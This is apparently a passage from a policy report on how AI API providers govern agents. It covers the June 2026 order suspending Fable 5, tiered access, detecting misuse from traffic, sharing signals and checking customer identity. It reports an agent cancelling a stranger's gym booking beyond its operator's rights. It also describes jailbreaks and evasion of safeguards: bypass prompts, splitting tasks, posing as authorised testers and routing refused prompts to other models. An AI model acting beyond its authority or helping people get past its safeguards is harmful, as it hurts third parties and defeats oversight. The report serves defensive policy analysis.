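Providers can also vary safeguards by customer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5, the version for general release, as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

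SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware and stealing data; "high-risk dual use", which could serve either attack or defence; low-risk dual use; and benign use. Fable blocks the first two groups but still allows many defensive and general IT tasks.

The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who finds a small gap in the filter should then reach only harmless material. But the margin also restricts legitimate users. For example, a volunteer who asks a home agent to look for security flaws in an open-source library may get the weaker model, and has little chance of joining a programme for selected organisations. Anthropic can narrow the margin as its classifiers improve, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that it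 did so for biology.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between customers. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, security professionals who verify their identity can use its models for defensive work that the standard safeguards might block.

Tiered access lets a provider sell a powerful model widely while keeping its most dangerous abilities for a few customers. But Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so someone who fully bypassed Fable's would have something close to Mythos. The US government appears to have issued its order because it feared such a bypass.

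### The order of June 2026

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

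Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from this result, and the government's letter gave no technical details to compare it with. But if the result is right, an operator could have got the same help by switching models.

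On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report over 99 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

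The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. At launch, Fable's safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Even a low error rate matters for agents because they make so many requests. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, an agent making 200 requests a day would get a false refusal about every five days.

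The episode is the best evidence so far of how fast access controls can work. One letter to one company stopped every agent that depended on either model, on any home computer in the world, without anyone having to find the computers or their owners. The order concerned foreign nationals and a cybersecurity risk, but it also cut off Americans and people using Fable for unrelated work. It would not have affected Bird's agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and would have only slightly inconvenienced MJ Rathbun's operator, who already switched among several providers.

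### Whether remote access is an export

US export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad or, in some cases, to share them with foreigners inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. BIS can send such a letter without first publishing a general rule.

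The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it against every foreigner in every country.

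The letter also depended on two new legal claims. The first was that an AI model is a controlled technology, although earlier controls had dealt with a model's weights (its parameters) or source code. The second was that access through an API is an export, although an operator in Melbourne who sends a prompt to Fable receives only the model's output, and the weights stay on the provider's servers.

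BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access for years. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluded that using cloud-based software remotely is not an export if no code or controlled technology is transferred. Another law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), described BIS's position the same way five months before the order.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped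 the case after Anthropic restored access. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether API access is an export.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that existing physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The law firm Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed new authority for what it did in June.

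However, the bill covers remote access only to items already subject to export-control law, so the government would still have to show that a model is such an item. Its coverage also depends on the user's nationality, so it could apply to Bird's agent in Melbourne but would not restrict an American running the same agent for the same purpose.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* lists no later step. On 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip-export bills to the year-end defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip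 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) does not name the Remote Access Security Act among them.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also formally removed an earlier control on model weights. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. No home agent uses computing power close to the threshold, so the rule has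 little bearing on individual operators.

### Who should decide

The June order also raised a political question, because a few officials had decided who could use a commercial product. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now controls the release of the most powerful models without authority from Congress. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the letter to Anthropic followed ten days later.

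On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. It launched the model more widely after the administration approved the release in July. The think tank sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The administration finished its framework in August but reportedly chose not to publish it.

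Secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect. In the think tank's hypothetical examples, officials give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The think tank also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which gives outsiders a reason to question the government's motives but doesn't show that the June order was retaliation.

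Sudden withdrawal can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reports that Legion said each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations. Fable had been available for only about three days, so Legion can't have depended on it for long. A company that had used a model for a year would have a stronger complaint.

Defenders of access controls can reasonably argue that they are needed. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that foreign adversaries should not be able to use over the internet technology they are barred from buying. If a bypass really did give attackers new abilities, waiting for Congress or a full court hearing could also be dangerous. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that presidents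 may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

Anthropic takes a similar position. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided that the process is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use in an attack. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials could publish a rating on this scale as the reason for a decision, and outsiders could dispute the rating, but the companies drafting the scale also sell the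 models or access to them.

These proposals deal with governments restricting models. They don't help an operator whose account a provider closes by mistake, although a home user loses access to the model in either case. A rule could let providers suspend an account immediately but require them to give a reason and a prompt appeal. The reason would sometimes have to be vague, because a precise one could show a criminal how to avoid the next suspension.

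Operators can switch providers, which limits both this power and what access controls can achieve. An operator with an API key from another provider can recover from a suspension in minutes, whether or not the suspension was deserved. Providers could prevent this by sharing lists of banned customers, or a government could order all of them to refuse the same person. A wrongly banned operator would then have no other provider to turn to, so the case for a published reason and an independent appeal would be much stronger.

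## Detecting harmful agents from API traffic

A provider has to notice a harmful agent before it can suspend the account, and its main evidence is the text of the agent's requests. Providers have caught serious criminals this way, but some had been active for weeks or months before they were caught.

### What the requests contain

A provider can learn more from the tool results in each request than from the operator's instructions. An operator may describe a job as routine maintenance, but if the agent downloads a stranger's mailbox, the provider receives whatever messages the agent reads.

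Timing and volume are also clues. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers whose agents kept up several operations per second, faster than any human could type. The agents also read far more text than they wrote. Investigators saw this as a sign that the model was sorting through stolen data, because a model explaining things to a human would write more. Providers can measure this easily because, according to Ansari, the major ones already record how many tokens the model reads, writes, retrieves from stored context and uses for reasoning in each request.

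These patterns show that software is in control, but not that it is doing harm. An OpenClaw agent that checks for messages every 30 minutes produces equally regular traffic.

A provider can often tell which harness sent a request, because harnesses have their own standard instructions and tool names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek searched incoming requests for strings typical of particular harnesses, including Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. DeepSeek did this to secretly forward some customers' requests to Claude and use the answers as training data. A provider could use the same method to identify requests from OpenClaw and check them more closely. But OpenClaw is open source, so an operator could rewrite the identifying text to avoid those checks.

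The provider can't see what people do with the model's output later. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write missile guidance software, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

### From a flagged request to a banned account

Detection usually begins with a classifier that checks individual requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and pain, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The application also named a military research institute, so investigators kept looking after the block. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

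A single request often looks harmless, so providers also analyse whole accounts and groups of accounts. In its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, Anthropic credits Clio, an automated analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy, with finding a Russian-speaking malware developer.

Examining accounts in groups matters because an attacker can keep each one inconspicuous. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a heavily used home agent making 200 requests a day would pass in four days. Anthropic looks for account details that point to the same reseller network, then tries to identify the organisation behind it.

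Human investigators then work out what the operator was doing and, if possible, who they are. In the espionage case this took ten days. The investigators used Claude to analyse the data and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a description of the team's work, adds that the team uses its findings in new classifiers and policies. It also lists intelligence partners and public information among the sources of leads, alongside the company's own detection tools.

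### How long the evidence lasts

Investigators can examine only the traffic that is still in a provider's logs. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 days for the advanced models covered by its extra safety terms. If a campaign had run for nine months, a 30-day log would cover only the last month, unless the provider had saved earlier material.

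OpenAI can approve some customers for "modified abuse monitoring", which leaves their content out of the logs, and it also offers zero data retention. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want such an arrangement. A classifier could still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back later to read the conversation.

The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its users' prompts, but its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. Anthropic concluded that it can't safely offer its most capable biology models without keeping some data.

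A regulator could require retention only for models with dangerous abilities, much as Google's extra terms do. Requiring it for all home agents would be harder to justify, because their requests can contain the operator's emails and files, as well as messages from people who never agreed to use an AI service. A longer retention period would help investigators, but it would also increase the amount of data that could be stolen.

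### What providers have caught

The table lists cases from Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports. The durations are minimums where the company gave only part of the timeline.

| Activity | How long it ran | Targets or victims | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | At least a month | At least 17 organisations | Staff searching for threats |
| Attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure, 2025 | Nine months | Telecoms companies, government databases and farm-management systems | Staff searching for threats |
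| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Start date undisclosed | About 30 organisations, with a handful of break-ins | Sustained activity |
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Stopped before its first prompt | None through Claude | Automated checks when the accounts were created |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | A month on stolen API keys | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Undisclosed |
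| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, 2026 | About three weeks on one stolen key | About 200 customers of one software company, among others | Undisclosed |
| Fake dating apps, 2026 | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people | Undisclosed |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, 2026 | Undisclosed | Listeners to a radio station | A tip from outside investigators |

The set-up in the extortion case closely resembles that of a home agent. The attacker ran Claude Code on their own machine under Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. In a file of standing instructions, the attacker told the model that they were an authorised tester with support contracts. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, stole data and analysed victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's automated systems did not flag the attacker. Staff found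 them through what the company calls ad hoc threat hunting, and only then began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

Detecting the espionage attack in mid-September 2025 depended on its persistence. The group's framework divided each attack among several instances of Claude, which did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The model also invented some findings and reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers.

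The 2026 cases show how little time a provider may have to respond. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In a 2025 case, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Human review the next day would be too late for the first victim, but it could still protect later ones.

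OpenAI's recent reports deal more with propaganda than with agents that break into computers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about data centres and tariffs. Some users asked ChatGPT to edit work reports explaining how they avoided detection on social networks. The posts attracted little or no attention. OpenAI did not disclose how long the accounts had been active or what first exposed them. In October it reported two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

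Google can combine what it sees in Gemini traffic with evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Gemini and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google announced that the group had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that discovering the exploit may have prevented this.

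Some harmful traffic comes from malware running on computers other than the attacker's. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some malware calls the Gemini API while it runs to get code for particular tasks. The provider may therefore receive the request during the attack.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the reports leave out any attacker whom no provider noticed. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases.

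### A million accounts, 100 of them harmful

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The detector would flag 99 harmful accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
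|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful accounts | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless accounts | About 5,000 | About 994,900 |

The detector flags about 5,100 accounts, of which 99 are harmful. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about 5,000 innocent customers. Reviewing each account for 15 minutes would take one person about 1,275 hours, or 32 working weeks.

For half the flagged accounts to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, or one harmless account in 10,000. Adding a second check is a more practical way to approach that share. If it kept 90 per cent of the harmful accounts on the list and only 2 per cent of the harmless ones, the provider would be left with about 89 harmful accounts and 100 harmless ones, which a small team could review in a week or two.

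That result depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both flag the word "exploit", a legitimate security tester will fail both. The second check should use other evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a known security company or whether the agent is attacking a system its operator owns.

The calculation also counts accounts, while most classifiers check individual requests. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests would flag a heavily used home agent by mistake about every five days. A provider that suspended accounts after one flag would soon lose most of its heavy users, so providers have to consider how serious the flags are and whether they form a pattern.

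### Harmful work that looks legitimate

Security testers and criminals scan the same systems, look for the same flaws and write similar code. They differ mainly in whether the owner gave permission, which the provider usually can't check. The espionage group exploited this by telling Claude that its members worked for real cybersecurity firms. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report broke into and extorted two companies, and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

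Attackers can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian operator developing spyware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less well when the operator later spread the work over smaller sessions. A Russian buyer used Claude to help obtain goods for military customers through other countries. Each price request and supplier search looked ordinary, and the purpose became clear only when investigators read them together.

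In the dating-app case, the harm was not visible even in whole conversations. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and nothing in the exchanges showed that users believed they were talking to people or how the company charged them. Over two weeks, the apps used more than 4,700 invented personalities and sent about 2.36 million messages.

Many people may also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to write a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The French-speaking hacktivist, by contrast, used many accounts, with software that rotated among stolen API keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

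Splitting work among providers is harder to counter, because a provider can't analyze requests it never received. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that this was becoming more common, and the 2026 report of the same name made the same point about attackers who use different models at different stages. The chikungunya platform's developers split their work systematically, sending more permissive models the biology prompts that Claude would refuse. They also wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude.

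MJ Rathbun's operator also switched among model providers. The company whose model wrote the attack on Scott Shambaugh probably received the agent's personality file and the information the agent had gathered about him. A harassment classifier could have flagged the draft, but a reviewer would have seen one angry blog post about a software dispute and might not have known that an unsupervised agent was about to publish it.

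### Would a monitor have caught the gym agent?

A monitor that checked only Andrew Bird's instructions would almost certainly have missed the cancellation. He wanted to book gym classes, and even his question about moving up the waitlist could have meant asking the gym politely.

The evidence was in the tool call that cancelled the stranger's reservation and in the result returned to the provider. A monitor that compared each action with the operator's authority could have detected that Bird had no right to cancel another member's reservation.

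In Aikido's imitation gym, the agent cancelled someone's reservation in two of ten runs. A detector that flagged every run of the booking task would have raised eight false alarms. To avoid them, it would have had to find the cancellations in the tool calls.

If the monitor read the transcript afterwards, the stranger would already have lost the place. To prevent that, the provider would have to check the tool call before sending it to the harness. It would also need enough context to judge the call, because a receptionist's agent might cancel other people's bookings all day with the gym's permission. The provider could hold back a cancellation and have the agent ask the operator to confirm it, but Bird might have said yes.

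### Sharing signals between providers

Providers already share some of what they find. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps and the chikungunya platform, and it publishes the internet addresses and domain names that some attackers use. Sharing can help, as in the North Korean case, where the group set up four accounts using infrastructure that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already identified in public reports. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

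A regulator could make this kind of exchange routine. Technical details such as malicious domains are the easiest to share, because they reveal little about ordinary customers. IP addresses need more care, since criminals often route traffic through other people's home connections.

Providers could also share the identities of operators they have banned for serious misuse. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. But this matching would miss an operator who signs up with a new email address and payment card, and it would flag the innocent owner of a stolen account.

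The privacy objection is strongest when providers share conversations. An agent's transcript may contain medical records, passwords and other people's messages, and a customer who trusted one company with this information did not agree to share it with competitors. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Supporters of sharing can reply that a warning rarely has to include the transcript. A provider could send an account identifier, the type of misuse and a confidence level, and release the conversation only through a legal process.

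Even a short warning can do damage if it is wrong. If the provider in the illustrative example shared all its flags before anyone reviewed them, about 5,000 innocent customers could lose access to every participating service. Providers should therefore share a customer's identity only after a person has confirmed the misuse, and the recipient should investigate rather than ban the customer automatically.

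The competition objection is that rivals could use a shared list to shut out a customer who is building a competing product, or to learn who buys from whom. This is plausible because AI companies have commercial reasons to accuse each other. In its 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities, and all of them compete with it. An independent body could hold the data, accept reports only for defined kinds of serious harm, and let regulators inspect its records. Each provider would still decide for itself what to do about the customer.

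Those safeguards leave open the question of who should take part. A banned operator could move to a Chinese lab's model if the scheme left those labs out, but including them would mean that American companies sent sensitive warnings to firms they accuse of fraud. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, also forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. That would give customers a reason to doubt how carefully either company would handle shared data.

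Sharing confirmed cases works when at least one provider has seen enough to recognise the harm. It would have done little about MJ Rathbun if each provider saw only coding work and a few sharp comments. To detect such an agent, providers would have to pool weak signals from people they had no firm reason to suspect, which would expose far more innocent customers. That may be worth considering to detect attacks on hospitals or work on dangerous viruses, but it is hard to justify for a hostile blog post.

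## Checking who the API customer is

A banned operator can return with a new email address and payment card, and the provider may not recognise them. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for stronger proof of identity, such as a passport or company records, but neither asks this of everyone who buys an API key. The checks also cover only the account holder, so they can miss anyone who reaches the model through a reseller or a stolen key.

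### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | When a provider may ask for it | How an operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | Someone can receive messages there. | When the account opens | Use a disposable address or number |
| Payment card | Someone can pay. The card's issuer may know who. | Before paid use | Use a stolen or virtual card |
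| Government ID and selfie | A person resembles the photo on an apparently genuine document. | Before access to certain models, or after signs of abuse | Pay someone else to take the check |
| Company records | The business exists. Ownership records may show who controls it. | Before access to some business products, or to enforce regional rules | Set up a shell company |
| Declared purpose | The customer has committed to a stated use. | On application for specialised models or restricted uses | Lie, or change the work later |

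A government ID gives the provider a customer's name, but it may not show other facts the provider needs, such as nationality. Both companies accept driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Anthropic could have verified every customer before the June export order and still not known which were foreign nationals.

Knowing who an operator is doesn't reveal what the agent will do, either. Andrew Bird could presumably have passed any of these checks, and his agent would still have cancelled the stranger's reservation. A verified name helps mainly afterwards, when a provider wants to keep someone out or a court wants to know who was responsible.

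### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI used to review what developers planned to build. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records an "App Review" process from March 2022. On 25 October that year OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. Instead, it would rely on automated and manual monitoring for violations. The changelog gives no reason, but reviewing every application would have become very difficult after ChatGPT came out three weeks later.

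Registration would suit home agents badly in any case. Bird might have registered his as a personal assistant, which would have been true.

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), organisations that completed them gained access to advanced models. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, require an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital driving licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

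For some products, OpenAI verifies the business, either alone or along with the person. The applicant gives the business's legal name and address, and may also have to supply a tax or registration number, describe the business's activities or intended use, and prove their authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records. A customer who fails verification keeps their existing access, so the check limits access only to particular models and features.

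Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to run a similar check, which requires a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says customers may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Failing can have worse consequences than at OpenAI. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it.

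Anthropic's privacy policy has covered the data from these checks since 8 July 2026. But PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reports that the policy changes apply only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max). An operator who connects a harness with an API key normally buys access under separate commercial terms.

Anthropic also restricts customers by ownership. In September 2025 it excluded companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, as its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

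A further update took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it excludes any business that is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that people or organisations there control or majority-own. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

An employee's passport can't show who owns the company, and company records may not either. Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to the lab. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations as training data.

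### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, businesses have needed OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model to power their own features are exempt. OpenAI stopped requiring advance review for developers four years earlier and has now brought it back only for intermediaries.

*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that an approved intermediary must maintain safeguards in line with OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and help enforce bans, so that a user banned from one service can't join another. OpenAI has published few details of how it will enforce the rule.

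The intermediary can also send a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes one end user from another without revealing their names to OpenAI. For its restricted cybersecurity models, OpenAI says it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if it detects suspicious activity and the customer has supplied no identifiers. If each user has an identifier, it may cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings.

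This arrangement protects innocent users and keeps their names from the model provider. But the identifier is only as reliable as the intermediary's sign-up process, because someone who can quickly open a second account can also get a second identifier.

### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic described a proxy network that resold access to Claude through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from labs copying Claude with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most often.

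Its September report gives separate figures for several labs. The final column divides the requests by the number of accounts and days.

| Lab | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
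| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

The averages are rough because traffic may have been uneven and the same accounts may have carried other customers' requests. Moonshot's traffic still would not have stood out when looking at accounts individually, since an idle OpenClaw agent makes about 32 requests a day.

Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home connections. After Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

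These cases are good evidence that requiring an email address and a payment card doesn't keep determined customers out. They are weaker evidence about government ID, because Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the accounts had passed a document check. If each account had needed a different person's passport and face, replacing 5,000 accounts would have required 5,000 accomplices or stolen identities, which a large lab might manage but few lone criminals could.

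### Resale and stolen keys

Many people who use these accounts never deal with the provider. Huxiu describes a Chinese market in which resellers register accounts in bulk, resell free credit or split one subscription among several customers. They combine these with stolen and leaked accounts into account pools and sell access at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. One seller on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, offered unlimited use for 44.9 yuan (roughly six dollars) a month.

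Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. It also forbids using stolen payment methods and using another account to get round a ban. These terms give an honest business a reason to stop, but they are unlikely to deter someone who has already broken the rules by opening 20,000 false accounts.

Some services openly let customers remain anonymous. In May 2026, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched b.ai, which offers access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Chinese models. Customers log in with a blockchain account and can pay without giving their names. By early July the service had more than two million users. Huxiu concludes that b.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't easily investigate anonymous customers.

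A cheap reseller can also be dangerous for the operator, because the harness carries out whatever tool calls the reseller sends back. An operator who uses one to avoid an ID check could lose control of the home computer. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a research paper cited by Huxiu, tested 28 paid resale services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal Amazon cloud credentials left as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency.

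Buyers may not even get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models*, another paper that Huxiu cites, compared official APIs with unofficial resellers. Performance was up to 47 per cent worse through the resellers, and nearly 46 per cent of tests of a model's identity failed to confirm it. Approval could therefore protect customers as well as help OpenAI find abusers. It would also protect OpenAI's revenue from resellers who charge a fraction of its prices.

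Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because even a perfect identity check can identify only the key's owner. A better defence is to limit where a key works. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI tells customers to list the permitted internet addresses before they send requests. A thief would then also need access to the owner's network to use the key. The same restriction could protect a home agent, although many home connections change address from time to time.

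### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades. In the United States, a bank generally collects a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. When the customer is a company, the bank usually also has to find out who owns 25 per cent or more of it. The bank then monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government.

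Criminals still move a lot of money through banks. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. This is a reason to doubt that ID checks alone would keep criminals away from AI models, although the estimate doesn't count the crimes that identity checks deterred or the convictions that bank records made possible. Criminals already recruit "money mules", people who let others use their bank accounts, and could also recruit people to open API accounts for them.

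A bank that becomes suspicious also has a better chance of limiting the damage. It can freeze money still in the account, while an AI provider can't undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's computer.

The bank's expenses continue after the account opens because staff have to investigate alerts and keep customer records up to date. An AI provider with a similar duty would need people to do the same work, but would have less income from each small customer to pay them. Someone trying an agent for a weekend may spend only a few dollars.

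### The cost of checking one million accounts

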